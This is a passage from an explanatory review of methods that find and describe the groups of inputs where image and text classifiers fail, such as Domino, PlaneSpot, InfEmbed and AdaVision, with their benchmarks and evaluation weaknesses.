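The baseline's success also exposes a weakness in precision-at-10. A cell of false alarms can score 100%, but that score doesn't measure how often the detector is right about people who wear glasses and no tie.

The researchers tested the descriptions separately, and only on natural images. They checked where the name of the planted slice, or a synonym, appeared in Domino's ranking of thousands of phrases.

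| Slice type | Settings in all | With natural images | Name ranked first | Name in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 202 | 177 | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 706 | 520 | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy label | 327 | 287 | 39.0% | 48.7% |

The top phrase is the exact planted name more than a third of the time, which is far better than chance with thousands of words to choose from. But a user who reads only that phrase would usually not see the name. A user who reads the top ten will see it about half the time, with no indication of which phrase is right. For X-rays and EEGs, Eyuboglu and colleagues gave examples instead of rates, and marked some of the top five phrases for X-ray slices as incorrect.

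### Some phrase is always nearest

Domino returns a phrase for every slice, even an incoherent one. In the car example, suppose a cluster is a random mixture of cars whose average, (0.91, 0.12), is almost the same as the average for all cars. The subtraction leaves (0.01, 0.02), and "a photo of a seat" still scores highest, at about 0.02. Domino lists the scores next to the phrases but sets no minimum, so a user has to notice that 0.02 is much less than 0.49.

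The step returns the phrase in the collection that has the highest dot product with the difference between the slice and its class, but the collection may not contain a suitable phrase, and most of the images may not fit the one returned. An average can lie between two unrelated groups, and even images close together in CLIP's space don't always share an attribute that a person would name. The step also uses only images from the validation set, so it can't establish whether the model fails on new images that fit the phrase, which later researchers tested directly.

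The phrases can be odd even when the cluster is good. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, ran Domino on a classifier that separates old faces from young ones. In its training data, old men outnumbered old women by four to one and young women outnumbered young men by the same ratio, so the classifier struggled with old women and young men. For one slice, Domino's top three phrases were "a photo of her debut album", "a photo of carole lombard" and "a photo of tina turner". A reader can guess that the slice involves women, but none of the phrases describes it.

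### Failure directions

Jain and colleagues proposed to describe the boundary between success and failure instead of a cluster. For each class, they train a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary. It predicts from an image's CLIP embedding whether the model under test will get the image right:

h(x) = w · x + b

Here x is the embedding, b is a constant and w is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. If an image has a very negative value of h, the model will probably get it wrong. To choose a caption, the method starts from a reference caption that fits the whole class, such as "a photo of a person". It subtracts the reference's embedding from each candidate's, leaving only what the candidate adds to the reference. It then rescales the difference to length 1 and picks the candidate with the most negative value of h.

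Cross-validation also provides a check that Domino lacks. If the errors have no consistent pattern, the support vector machine will do no better than chance at predicting errors it hasn't seen, and a user can ignore the caption. In a series of face classifiers, the cross-validation score rose as the link between age and sex in the training data grew stronger.

On the age classifier, 89% of the images that the method flagged as errors showed old women or young men, who made up 33% of the data. The candidate captions came from a list of about 300 that combined ages, sexes and recorded facial attributes, so a caption about something like a debut album could not appear. The top caption for errors in the "old" class was still "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face", although everyone in that class was labelled "old". The caption describes the direction from old people whom the model classifies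 correctly to those it misclassifies as young. It correctly points to women but wrongly describes the people in the slice as young.

Jain and colleagues tested the captions more systematically with CIFAR-100. In each broad class, they removed most of the training images for one narrow class, such as the beavers among the aquatic mammals. The caption for that narrow class ranked first in 80% of the 20 broad classes and in the top two in 95%. The method had only five captions to choose from, one for each narrow class, so random guessing would have scored 20% and 40%. Domino's naming test was much harder because it had thousands of candidates.

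The researchers also checked whether their captions held beyond the flagged images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method identified white cats on grass as hard for a classifier. The dataset has no labels for such cats, so the researchers ranked all the test photographs of cats by their closeness to the caption in CLIP space. Across the ten classes, the classifier did worse on the photographs nearest to the "hard" captions than on those nearest to the "easy" ones. This test goes further than Domino's evaluation because the nearest photographs include ones that the classifier got right. However, it is not an independent check, since CLIP was used to choose both the caption and the photographs.

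Chest X-rays were harder to describe in words. Among patients without fluid around the lungs, the images that the method flagged as hardest were blurrier and darker than usual, possibly because many were taken from front to back. Doctors use this view when a patient is too ill to stand, and it usually gives a less clear image. The method found the pattern, but the researchers needed hospital records to name it. Front-to-back images made up about 38% of the X-rays from these patients, but 55% of the classifier's errors and 60% of the flagged images. The published shares imply that the classifier raised a false alarm on about 18% of the front-to-back images and 9% of the others.

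The main limitation is that each class gets only one direction. If a classifier fails on dogs in water and also on dogs at night, a single boundary has to cover both. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on photographs of six classes, each usually shown in one setting, such as grass or water. Each class also appeared in five other settings, which gave 30 hidden slices. When the usual setting accounted for 95% of the images, precision-at-10 was 0.19 for failure directions, 0.27 for Domino and 0.62 for the paper's own method, also called FACTS.

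FACTS first trains a copy of the classifier with a heavy penalty on large weights, which forces it to rely on the easiest cue, usually the setting. The examples that contradict this cue then stand out, and a mixture model groups them within each class. On two older benchmarks with at most one hidden slice per class, FACTS and Domino tied. Precision-at-10 overstates how well both methods work. On harder data, FACTS recovered on average 34% of each hidden slice and Domino 15%. Yenamandra and colleagues designed FACTS only for spurious correlations, not for wrong or ambiguous labels.

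### Captions tested on generated images

Once a failure has a description in words, an image generator can produce new examples of it. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used this to test each caption before they accepted it. They were looking for captions z that satisfy this condition for a class y:

failure rate on images of y that fit z > failure rate on images of y in general

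This is close to the requirement that a description should generalise, except that the population consists of generated images.

They started with a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and had Imagen, an image generator, produce pictures until an ImageNet classifier had made enough mistakes. They could group the mistakes by the wrong answer and by visual similarity. Flamingo, a captioning model, then described the failures in several short sentences, for example that the background was blurred and that the fly was on a yellow flower. Imagen produced a new batch from the full caption, and the researchers compared the failure rates. Finally, they tried the sentences one at a time and dropped adjectives to find the shortest caption that still caused the failure. For the fly, it was enough to say that it was on a flower, without specifying that the flower was yellow.

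| Prompt | All failures | One specific mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.48% | 0.0014% (bee) |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | 0.72% (bee) |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 0.00047% (chain-link fence) |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | 1.73% (chain-link fence) |
| Persian cat | 0.11% | 0.00022% (snow leopard) |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | 0.0032% (snow leopard) |

Some of the ratios are very large. The classifier was 3,721 times as likely to mistake a crayfish for a fence when the crayfish was in a net. Yet it failed on just over 6% of the crayfish in nets and 4% of the flies on flowers. None of the three captions would count as an error slice under the 10-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, since the largest gap is 5.4 points. The generated pictures were also easier than real ImageNet photographs, where the classifier failed on 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish.

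Wiles and colleagues repeated the test with other sources of images, using 30 per prompt. With pictures from DALL-E 2, another generator, the classifier mistook nine of the flies on flowers for bees and none of the other flies. With real photographs from Google Image Search, the number of bee mistakes rose from zero to two when the flies were on flowers, and the number of fence mistakes rose from zero to four. If the flower made no difference, both bee mistakes would fall among the flower photographs about one time in four. The equivalent chance for the four fence mistakes is about one in 18, so the real photographs support the descriptions only weakly.

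The real photographs are useful because generated images can be mislabeled. Even for unambiguous prompts, the generator produced the wrong object 1.45% of the time, which is higher than the classifier's failure rate on any of the plain prompts. When a classifier labels a picture "bee" and the picture was meant to show a fly on a flower, it may really show a bee.

Generated images also don't match how common things are in the real world. About 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated 1 in 10,000 real ones. The classifier failed on 8.15% of Persian cats in snow, a much higher rate than for those on green backgrounds, but the automatic search returned the green background. Like Spotlight, the method can't prove that a model has no failures. Wiles and colleagues also found failures that were hard to describe in words, though easy to see. In one, the classifier mistook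 a crayfish for a fence, and the caption mentioned the crayfish's colour and antennae but nothing that would reproduce the mistake.

### Keywords from captions of errors

Bias-to-Text needs neither a prepared list of phrases nor an image generator. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, run a captioning model on all the images of a class that the classifier got wrong and extract up to 20 common keywords from the captions. Many of these describe the whole class. On Waterbirds, a data set of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, the most frequent words in the captions of misclassified waterbirds included "species" and "bird". A second step therefore scores each keyword with CLIP:

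score = average similarity to misclassified images − average similarity to correctly classified images

"Bird" scores −0.09 because it fits both groups equally well. "Bamboo" scores 2.85 and "forest" 2.27, which shows that the classifier has trouble with waterbirds on land. For a classifier of blond hair, "man" scores 1.06 and "actress" −1.63. Domino would return its nearest phrase in all these cases, whereas here the user knows to discard a keyword that scores near zero.

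The keywords also pointed to problems that the data sets had no labels for. CLIP, used as an ImageNet classifier, tended to mistake ants for bees when there was a flower in the picture. An ImageNet classifier failed on wardrobes from low-income countries because they often stand in dark rooms. The keyword for these images was "cave", which is a useful clue, but a person still has to work out what it means. In other cases the labels were wrong. The keyword "bee" appeared for images that ImageNet labelled as flies but that actually showed bees.

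Kim and colleagues validate the score by its correlation of −0.95 with what they call subgroup accuracy, measured over the keywords for waterbirds. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures depend on the same CLIP similarities between the keyword and the same images. They calculate subgroup accuracy by ranking the images by similarity and measuring how well the ranking separates correct from incorrect predictions. The score also compares these similarities, and neither measure uses labels for what the images show, so the two are bound to correlate strongly.

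A better test of the keywords is to use them to repair the classifier. The researchers used CLIP to sort the training images into groups based on the keywords, then retrained the classifier to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on the worst group, measured with the true labels, rose from 47.7% to 90.4% for blond hair and from 62.6% to 90.7% for Waterbirds. Retraining with the true group labels gave almost the same results, 90.0% and 89.9%. The keywords therefore identified real groups on which the original classifier failed. But a good result after retraining doesn't show that every keyword is meaningful, because the worst-group accuracy was still 90.0% when the researchers added the meaningless keyword "face" to "man".

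On the same two data sets, Bias-to-Text identified members of the hidden groups more accurately than Domino or failure directions did. But people had helped it by sorting the keywords into groups such as "land background" and writing prompts for each data set.

The keywords also depend on the words the captioning model uses. If no caption mentions a chest drain, for example, "drain" cannot become a keyword. Five captioning models all produced "man", "forest" and "beach", but they differed on finer terms such as "rainforest" and "lake". Kim and colleagues warn that models trained on web images may not write informative captions for medical or satellite images.

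## Recovering planted failures: controlled tests from 2022 to 2025

Domino's benchmark does not score returned groups that match no planted slice, so it cannot count false discoveries. Distinguishing false discoveries from real weaknesses that nobody planted would require listing every coherent group in the data and measuring the model's accuracy on each, which Plumb and colleagues consider unrealistic for photographs. In 2022 they instead built data simple enough that they could know all of a model's error slices.

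### SpotCheck

SpotCheck generates drawings that may contain a square, a rectangle, a circle or text. Objects can be blue or orange, solid or striped, normal-sized or small. The background can be white or grey, plain or speckled. In each data set, six to eight of these features vary at random. A neural network learns to tell whether a drawing contains a square.

Plumb and colleagues built 100 experimental settings, each with one to three planted slices. A planted slice is defined by five to seven feature values, such as a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text. The researchers mislabeled every training image in the slice, so the network learned to give the wrong answer there, and they kept the test labels correct. The trained networks got about 99% of the images outside the planted slices right and almost none of those inside, which rules out other error slices.

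Mislabelling a whole group is a crude way to plant a slice, but gentler methods often failed. Flipping half the labels at random produced all the intended slices in 36 of 50 trial settings, and flipping 30% did so in only five. Leaving the group out of the training data never worked, because a network could still recognise, for example, an orange striped square on a speckled background without having seen one before.

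There must also be only one correct way to divide the planted failures into slices. If a model fails whenever the background is grey or speckled, its failures could be divided into "grey" plus "white and speckled", or into "speckled" plus "grey and plain". A method that returned the second pair would score zero against the first, although both describe the failures perfectly. SpotCheck avoids this by making any two planted slices differ in at least two features.

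### Discovery rate and false discovery rate

With every true slice known, it is possible to count both misses and false alarms. A returned group belongs to a true slice if at least 80% of the group's images come from that slice. A true slice counts as found if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. Then:

discovery rate = true slices found ÷ all true slices

false discovery rate = returned groups that belong to no true slice ÷ all returned groups

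Suppose an animal detector has two true error slices, one of 100 zebra photographs and one of 50 photographs of elephants with people, and a method returns four non-overlapping groups.

| Returned group | Images | Images from a true slice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly zebras with people | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Mostly zebras without people | 45 | 40 | 89% |
| Elephants | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Dogs | 40 | 0 | 0% |

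The two zebra groups together contain 85 of the 100 zebras, so the zebra slice counts as found. Plumb and colleagues allow groups to be combined because a person who saw both could work out that the problem is zebras in general. The elephant group is too broad to count. The discovery rate is therefore 1 in 2 and the false discovery rate is 2 in 4. If both thresholds were 50% instead of 80%, the elephant group would just qualify, raising the discovery rate to 2 in 2 and lowering the false discovery rate to 1 in 4.

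The published false discovery rates are calculated more leniently than the formula specifies. Plumb and colleagues let each method return ten groups, but count only as far down its ranked list as needed to reach its discovery rate. If the table is in ranked order, the count at the 80% thresholds stops after the zebras, and the false discovery rate is zero. They also leave out settings in which the method found nothing.

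### PlaneSpot

Plumb and colleagues also proposed a method of their own, PlaneSpot, based on the idea that clustering is easier with fewer dimensions. It works on one class at a time:

1. It takes each image's embedding from the second-to-last layer of the model under test.
2. It compresses these embeddings to two numbers per image with scvis, a technique that biologists developed to tell cell types apart. The result is a flat map on which similar images lie close together.
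3. It adds a third number, the model's confidence in the right answer multiplied by a small weight.
4. It fits a mixture model to the three numbers, choosing the number of clusters by a standard criterion that penalises extra ones.
5. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

In tuning runs, PlaneSpot found 57% of the planted slices without the confidence score and 95% with it. Its discovery rate fell from 85% to 53% when it used 16 dimensions instead of two.

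The researchers compared PlaneSpot with Domino, Spotlight (which searches for regions of high loss) and Barlow (which fits a decision tree to features from a separate network). They then repeated the comparison on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labeled objects. The task was to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture, and the planted slices were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". They lowered both thresholds to 50% because real photographs are harder.

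| Method | Discovery rate, drawings | False discovery rate, drawings | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Even with the easier thresholds, the best method found fewer than half of the slices planted in photographs. Plumb and colleagues could not calculate a false discovery rate for COCO because they knew only the slices they had planted there. Planting was also less reliable, as the models learned all the intended slices in only 65 of 90 settings. The researchers discarded the rest.

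Domino overtook Spotlight on photographs partly because it uses CLIP's embedding, and CLIP learned mostly from photographs rather than drawings of coloured shapes. When Plumb and colleagues instead gave Domino the embedding from the model being tested, its discovery rate on the drawings rose from 0.64 to 0.80.

All four methods had an advantage that ordinary users lack, because the researchers tuned their settings on 20 other SpotCheck data sets with known slices. These settings strongly affect the results. Halving or doubling Spotlight's minimum region size from its best values cut its discovery rate from 88% to less than 50%. Barlow found 7% of the slices with a tree three questions deep, the limit its inventors had used, and 48% with a depth of 11.

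### What makes a slice hard to find

Every method did worse when a model had more error slices. Domino's benchmark plants a single slice in each model, so Plumb and colleagues warn that its results may be too optimistic. On COCO, Domino beat PlaneSpot when a model had one broad slice but did worse than PlaneSpot when it had several.

Every method except Spotlight also had more trouble finding narrow slices. A narrower definition usually fits fewer images, so this partly reflects the size of the slice. On COCO, the two effects were hard to separate at first because models meant to learn several slices often failed to learn the narrow ones. The researchers therefore ran separate experiments that each varied only one factor, and both effects remained.

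All the methods were also more likely to miss a slice if its definition included the position of the square, above or below the middle of the image. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the model's own embedding, were less sensitive to which features the definition included than Domino and Barlow, which use an outside network's embedding.

Many of the misses happened because a method merged two true slices into one group. In the slices that PlaneSpot missed, an average of 57% of the images were in merged groups, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. Plumb and colleagues inspected PlaneSpot's maps for the ten settings with the most merging, and in eight of them the slices were clearly separate by eye, so the map held the necessary information but the clustering step did not use it. Merging is a particular problem for descriptions because the only simple phrase that fits a group containing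 both "zebras" and "elephants with people" may be "animals", which is far too broad.

### Wrong for the same reason

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, define coherence differently. For them a slice is coherent if the model's mistakes in it are "wrong for the same reason", and they look for the reason in the training data. Their method, InfEmbed, relies on influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example would change if one training example were missing:

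influence of z′ on z = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z′ is the training example and z is the test example. The gradient ∇L lists how the loss on an example changes as each of the network's weights changes, and H describes how the average loss curves around the trained weights. InfEmbed treats two test examples as having the same reason for their errors if the same training examples influence them in the same way. Comparing these influences directly would require one number per training example for each test example, so InfEmbed compresses each gradient to about 100 numbers, chosen so that the dot product of two compressed gradients approximates the influence. It then groups the test examples by running k-means on their compressed gradients.

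If only the network's last layer counts, and H is ignored, the similarity between two examples has a simple form:

similarity = (y − p)·(y′ − p′) × (x·x′)

The x terms are the examples' embeddings, y is the right answer and p is the predicted probabilities. If a classifier gives a collapsed lung a 0.1 probability of being collapsed, y − p is (0.9, −0.9), with "collapsed" listed first and "healthy" second. When this lung is compared with another missed in the same way, the first factor is 1.62. The factor is −1.62 if the second lung is healthy but classified as collapsed with 90% confidence, and 0.18 if it is collapsed and correctly classified with 90% confidence. InfEmbed therefore tends to separate misses from false alarms without a weight like Domino's γ.

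On ImageNet, InfEmbed found 25 slices with accuracy of 40% or less. One contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The images that contributed most to the errors all contained a clock hand, which the network apparently confuses with a thin snake. The errors in this slice may well share one cause, but nobody would group snakes with clocks or guess the cause from the slice's images alone. A slice can therefore be coherent in Wang and colleagues' sense even if its images share no concept that a person would recognise.

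The list of harmful training examples can help explain a slice, though a person still has to notice what the examples have in common. In one test, the researchers added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one age group, so the network would rely on the mark and fail on unmarked X-rays from that group. InfEmbed found the failing group each time, and about 80% of the most harmful training examples carried the mark.

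A test on news articles shows how the returned slices can mislead. The classifier made 475 mistakes on 7,600 articles, and InfEmbed returned nine slices with a combined accuracy of 3%. One slice held 45 business stories, all of which the classifier had labelled "world", and Wang and colleagues suggest that country names may have caused the mistake. But the nine slices contain about 438 of the mistakes and only about 14 articles that the classifier labelled correctly, so the 0% accuracy on those 45 stories doesn't show how accurate the classifier is on business stories that name a country.

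On Domino's benchmark, InfEmbed had a higher precision-at-10 than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and slice type. The largest gain was on rare slices in natural images, 0.65 against 0.40. On a reduced version of SpotCheck, InfEmbed's discovery rate was 0.91 and PlaneSpot's was 0.85, a difference smaller than the standard error of 0.09 on InfEmbed's rate. InfEmbed also had the highest false discovery rate of the five methods listed, 0.15.

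### Measuring coherence without labels

For their geometric measure of coherence, Yu and colleagues link each image to its nearest neighbours in an embedding space such as CLIP's and count the links inside a slice:

manifold compactness = links between members of the slice ÷ number of members

A slice of 100 images with 600 links among them scores 6. The name comes from the idea that real images occupy a thin, curved surface (a manifold) within the embedding space. Short steps between neighbours follow that surface, while a straight line between distant images may leave it. In a collection of celebrity portraits, compactness rose every time the researchers narrowed a group, for example from blond people to blond men. Variance, a simpler measure of spread, wrongly indicated that blond men were less alike than blond people in general.

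Their search method, MCSD, gives each image a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the loss on image i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the importance of coherence. A cap on the total weight limits the size of the slice. To find another slice, the user removes the first and runs the search again. MCSD needs only losses, so it also works for tasks such as object detection.

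Yu and colleagues tested it on 886 of the settings in Domino's benchmark, all with natural images. These are the precision-at-10 scores:

| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

MCSD also had the highest compactness, but that is weak evidence because its objective includes compactness. PlaneSpot came last on precision, a more independent measure, although it came first on SpotCheck. One likely reason is that MCSD and Domino use CLIP embeddings, while PlaneSpot and Spotlight use embeddings from the model being tested. SpotCheck's models also fail almost completely on the planted slices, whereas a slice in Domino's benchmark needs a gap of only 10 points. A method's rank therefore depends heavily on how the researchers planted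 the failures. Scores also vary between studies. Domino's precision on rare slices in natural images was 0.40 in Wang and colleagues' tests and 0.525 here, a difference larger than MCSD's lead over Domino.

In driving scenes, the slice MCSD found for pedestrians seemed to consist of night-time images. For chest X-rays of healthy patients, the sampled images all showed the left side of the body, and the classifier was 63% accurate on the returned set, compared with 91% for healthy patients overall.

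### A benchmark for text

Most of these tests use images, but *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for text classifiers and a method called Edisa. Like Domino, Edisa fits a mixture model to embeddings, labels and predictions. Its main change is to replace the label with an error distance, which is the right answer minus the predicted probabilities. The distance records how far off the model was as well as whether it was wrong, and Hua and colleagues found that using it made the method easier to tune.

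The benchmark's "discover" test checks whether error slices also predict errors on new data. A method learns its slices from labelled texts, then flags new texts that fall into the same slices without using their labels. The score is the share of flagged texts that the classifier misclassifies. Hua and colleagues averaged this score over nine data sets for classifiers built on three language models.

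| Language model | Edisa | Domino | Least confident texts | Random texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.3% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 31.2% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 31.6% |
| ELECTRA | 51.2% | 37.7% | 47.3% | 18.1% |

Domino did worse than picking the texts on which the classifier was least confident. Edisa beat that baseline by 12, 7 and 4 points, so its slices contain some information beyond the classifier's confidence. Some individual results are based on very few texts, only six in one case.

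The "explain" test uses 38 features that software can detect, such as negation, sentence length or a mention of religion. It plants a failure by mixing misclassified texts that share a feature with an equal number of random texts. On average, Edisa's error slices captured 59% of the planted texts and Domino's captured 54%. Results ranged from 12% for Edisa on one set of texts labelled by sentiment to 95% on sentences labelled by grammaticality. Precision was only 19% for both methods, which is hard to interpret because about half of each mixture was planted.

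On real data sets, Hua and colleagues explain a slice by any feature that is significantly more common inside it than outside. They test each feature in each slice separately at the 5% level, so with many slices some of these explanations will be due to chance. A feature can also be common in a slice without causing its errors.

### Describable by construction

Eyuboglu and colleagues define their planted slices by existing annotations and note that they therefore know each slice is coherent. This makes scoring easier, but it is also the main objection to tests of this kind. If researchers plant only failures that have a description, recovering them can't show that natural failures have one. A discovery rate of 0.88 means that a method usually finds describable failures of a certain kind when they exist. That rate would be the same whether 90% or 10% of a real model's errors fell into groups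 that people could name.

Yu and colleagues also point out that slices built from annotations leave out any pattern that nobody annotated, and Johnson and colleagues note that such tests measure only the rediscovery of known errors. *HiBug2* (2025) states that "Error slices have no ground truths." In one of its experiments, repairing a single slice also improved accuracy on slices with overlapping descriptions, so several descriptions may refer to the same fault. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that one true slice may correspond to several returned slices, or several true slices to one returned slice, so the share of slices found depends on the matching rule. Newer work still relies on known slices. *CB-SLICE* (2026) supplements precision-at-10 with the share of each true slice that its best match contains. This penalises a method for finding only a small part of a slice but doesn't solve these problems.

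Plumb and colleagues accept that planted slices may differ from natural ones, but defend controlled tests as a way to compare methods and learn why they fail, which requires a known answer. The three trends they checked on COCO, including the effects of having several slices and of defining them narrowly, matched those in SpotCheck's drawings. They describe success on simple images as a "stepping-stone" and warn against treating SpotCheck's discovery rates as estimates for real data. This defence is reasonable, but it does not show how many natural failures people can describe.

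They also looked at some natural failures by making PlaneSpot's maps for models trained in the ordinary way. The maps showed many weaknesses reported in earlier studies, but some of the earlier descriptions turned out to be wrong. One study had suggested that an ImageNet classifier relied on people's hands to recognise a tench, a kind of fish, which implies that it should fail on tench that nobody is holding. Plumb and colleagues tested the classifier on photographs from Google Images, and it recognised all 40 tench in people's hands, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 underwater. "Tench underwater" is therefore a better description of the failure, though the evidence is thin. If the classifier were equally good at recognising held and underwater tench, the five mistakes in those two sets would still all fall among the underwater photographs about one time in 37.

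Other natural failures did not have the clear edges of a planted slice. A model that detects baseball gloves was less confident when people had gloves but were not on a baseball field. But its confidence declined gradually across the map and was already lower for neighbouring images that did show baseball fields, so "not on a baseball field" describes the worst part of the region but not where the problem begins. Some weaknesses appeared as tiny clusters or scattered outliers, which a mixture model is likely to miss. Others, such as ties without people, were spread over several clusters, which someone would have to combine to reach the right description.

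Plumb and colleagues therefore proposed a test that does not require knowing the true slices. A person looks at a returned group and describes where the model seems to fail. The researchers then measure the model's accuracy on new images that match the description.

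## Checking descriptions on new data: two studies from 2022 and 2023

Plumb and colleagues proposed a test that uses new images because a method that searches for errors returns a biased sample of the group. In their example, a detector recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. Suppose the test set contains 500 such photographs and the method returns 20 of the detector's 50 errors. This slice is perfectly coherent, and the detector's accuracy on it is 0%. But if the detector also recognises 90% of zebras in general, there is no performance gap between zebras with people and zebras overall.

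The bias doesn't require a method to return only errors. If it returns 40% of the errors in the group and 2% of the correct predictions, the slice has 20 errors and 9 correct predictions, which is an accuracy of 31%. In general:

accuracy on the returned set = *b* × *A* ÷ (*b* × *A* + *a* × (1 − *A*))

Here *A* is the model's true accuracy on the group, *a* is the share of the group's errors that the method returns, and *b* is the share of the group's correct predictions that it returns. The result equals *A* only when *a* equals *b*, and a method that favours errors makes *a* larger than *b*. Johnson and colleagues call this "a feature (rather than a bug)" of methods designed to return sets with many errors.

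A fair test has to choose images by whether they fit the description, regardless of whether the model got them right. The model would get about five wrong in a random 50 of the 500 zebra photographs, so the false description would fail. Running the same method on a second data set would not help, because the method would pick out errors there too.

### AdaVision

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, a tool that lets a user look for a model's failures by typing a topic, such as "stop sign". AdaVision searches LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images from the web, for the images whose CLIP embeddings are nearest to that of the phrase, and runs the model under test on them. The user then marks a few of the results as passes, failures or off-topic.

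For the next round, AdaVision picks up to three of the marked images, preferring those that the model got wrong with high confidence. It averages their embeddings with random weights and searches from a point between that average and the phrase:

new query = [sin((1 − λ)θ) × image average + sin(λθ) × phrase] ÷ sin θ

θ is the angle between the two embeddings and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. When λ is 1 the search uses only the phrase, and when λ is 0 it uses only the images. The new results therefore tend to stay on topic and resemble earlier failures. Two small classifiers, which AdaVision retrains after every round, move likely failures to the top of the list and likely off-topic images to the bottom.

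The user can reword the topic as a pattern emerges, for example by narrowing "stop sign" to stop signs covered in snow. When a topic is exhausted, the language model GPT-3 suggests others. It is prompted with questions, such as what conditions would make a stop sign hard to see, and with the topics on which the tested model has failed most often so far.

Forty people with training in machine learning tried the tool on commercial and research models. Each did one round of 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and another with a version that searched only by the topic's name. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. With it, 28 of them found a topic with at least eight or ten failures, depending on the task, compared with 16 using the name-only version.

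These counts do not show that the topics describe real weaknesses. AdaVision steers its search towards failures, so a user could collect ten failures from a group that the model usually gets right, as in the zebra example. Gao and colleagues therefore tested the topics on images that the users had not seen.

### AdaVision and Domino on fresh images

The test covered six ImageNet classes: banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle. Testers spent 20 minutes on each class, looking for failures of ViT-H/14, a large and accurate classifier. Gao and colleagues took the five topics per class with the most failures, such as "banana on kitchen countertop" and "witch flying on a broom". They compared these with five slices per class from Domino, which clusters images by content, label and prediction. One version of Domino captioned its slices by filling in templates with the language model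 BERT. The other captioned each image with the model OFA and kept the caption nearest to the cluster's average.

For each topic or caption, the researchers retrieved the nearest LAION-5B images and judged the first 50 that matched it, skipping any that a tester had already seen. They counted a failure when the classifier predicted an object that was not in the image. The table shows the average failure rates, including those for ResNet-50, an older and weaker classifier. Domino produced separate slices for ResNet-50, but the researchers reused the AdaVision topics from ViT-H/14.

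| Images | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVision topics | 28.47% | 56.93% |
| Domino, template captions | 8.6% | 20.44% |
| Domino, OFA captions | 7.33% | 25.45% |
| ImageNet validation photographs | 11.47% | 23.67% |
| "A photo of a" plus the class name | 1.33% | 15.7% |

ViT-H/14 failed less often on images for Domino's captions than on ImageNet photographs, but about six times as often as on images for the generic prompt. Whether the captions describe images on which the model fails unusually often therefore depends on which of these two baselines, shown in the last two rows, is the right one.

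The ImageNet figure is a less suitable baseline than the generic prompt, which has the same image source, search method and marking rule as the captions. The ImageNet figure comes from different photographs, each with only one accepted answer. If a photograph labelled "banana" also shows a bowl, "bowl" is an error under ImageNet's rule, but Gao and colleagues would count it as correct.

Even so, the generic prompt probably retrieves images that are too easy. The images nearest to "a photo of a banana" tend to show the banana clearly, and a caption that adds a setting will retrieve busier images whether or not the setting causes failures. In Johnson and colleagues' study, the model recognised the broccoli in 88% of the 100 images nearest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli images. The nearest images were easier in four of the five classes, all except skis.

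A later part of the AdaVision study used 19 control topics that named other objects, such as "microwave in kitchen". ViT-H/14 failed on 8.7% of these images, about the same rate as for Domino's captions. The control topics are not a neutral sample either, because Gao and colleagues chose them for their similarity to known failures.

AdaVision's topics beat both baselines by at least 17 points on both classifiers. Domino's average never beats even the generic prompt by 10 points, the margin its inventors used to define an error slice. Its largest lead over that prompt is 9.8 points, with the OFA captions on ResNet-50.

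These averages also overstate how well Domino did, because they leave out its worst captions. Across the two classifiers, 61.6% of the template captions and 33.3% of the OFA captions were nonsensical or did not mention the right object. One caption for sandals was "a photo of skiing at sandal", and one for lemons described three oranges and an apple. The 8.6% for ViT-H/14 is based on only about ten captions. Some of the sensible captions did not identify the cause of the errors. For example, ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of the new images that matched "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom".

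However, Domino had much less data. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, and ViT-H/14 gets about six of them wrong on average. Domino sorts the 50 photographs into 25 clusters before choosing five, so an average cluster has two photographs. With the usual error weight, γ = 10, the slices contained no errors. Gao and colleagues raised the weight to 40 and found that higher values made the clusters too incoherent. AdaVision had five billion images to search and 20 minutes of a person's attention for each class, which may explain much of its lead.

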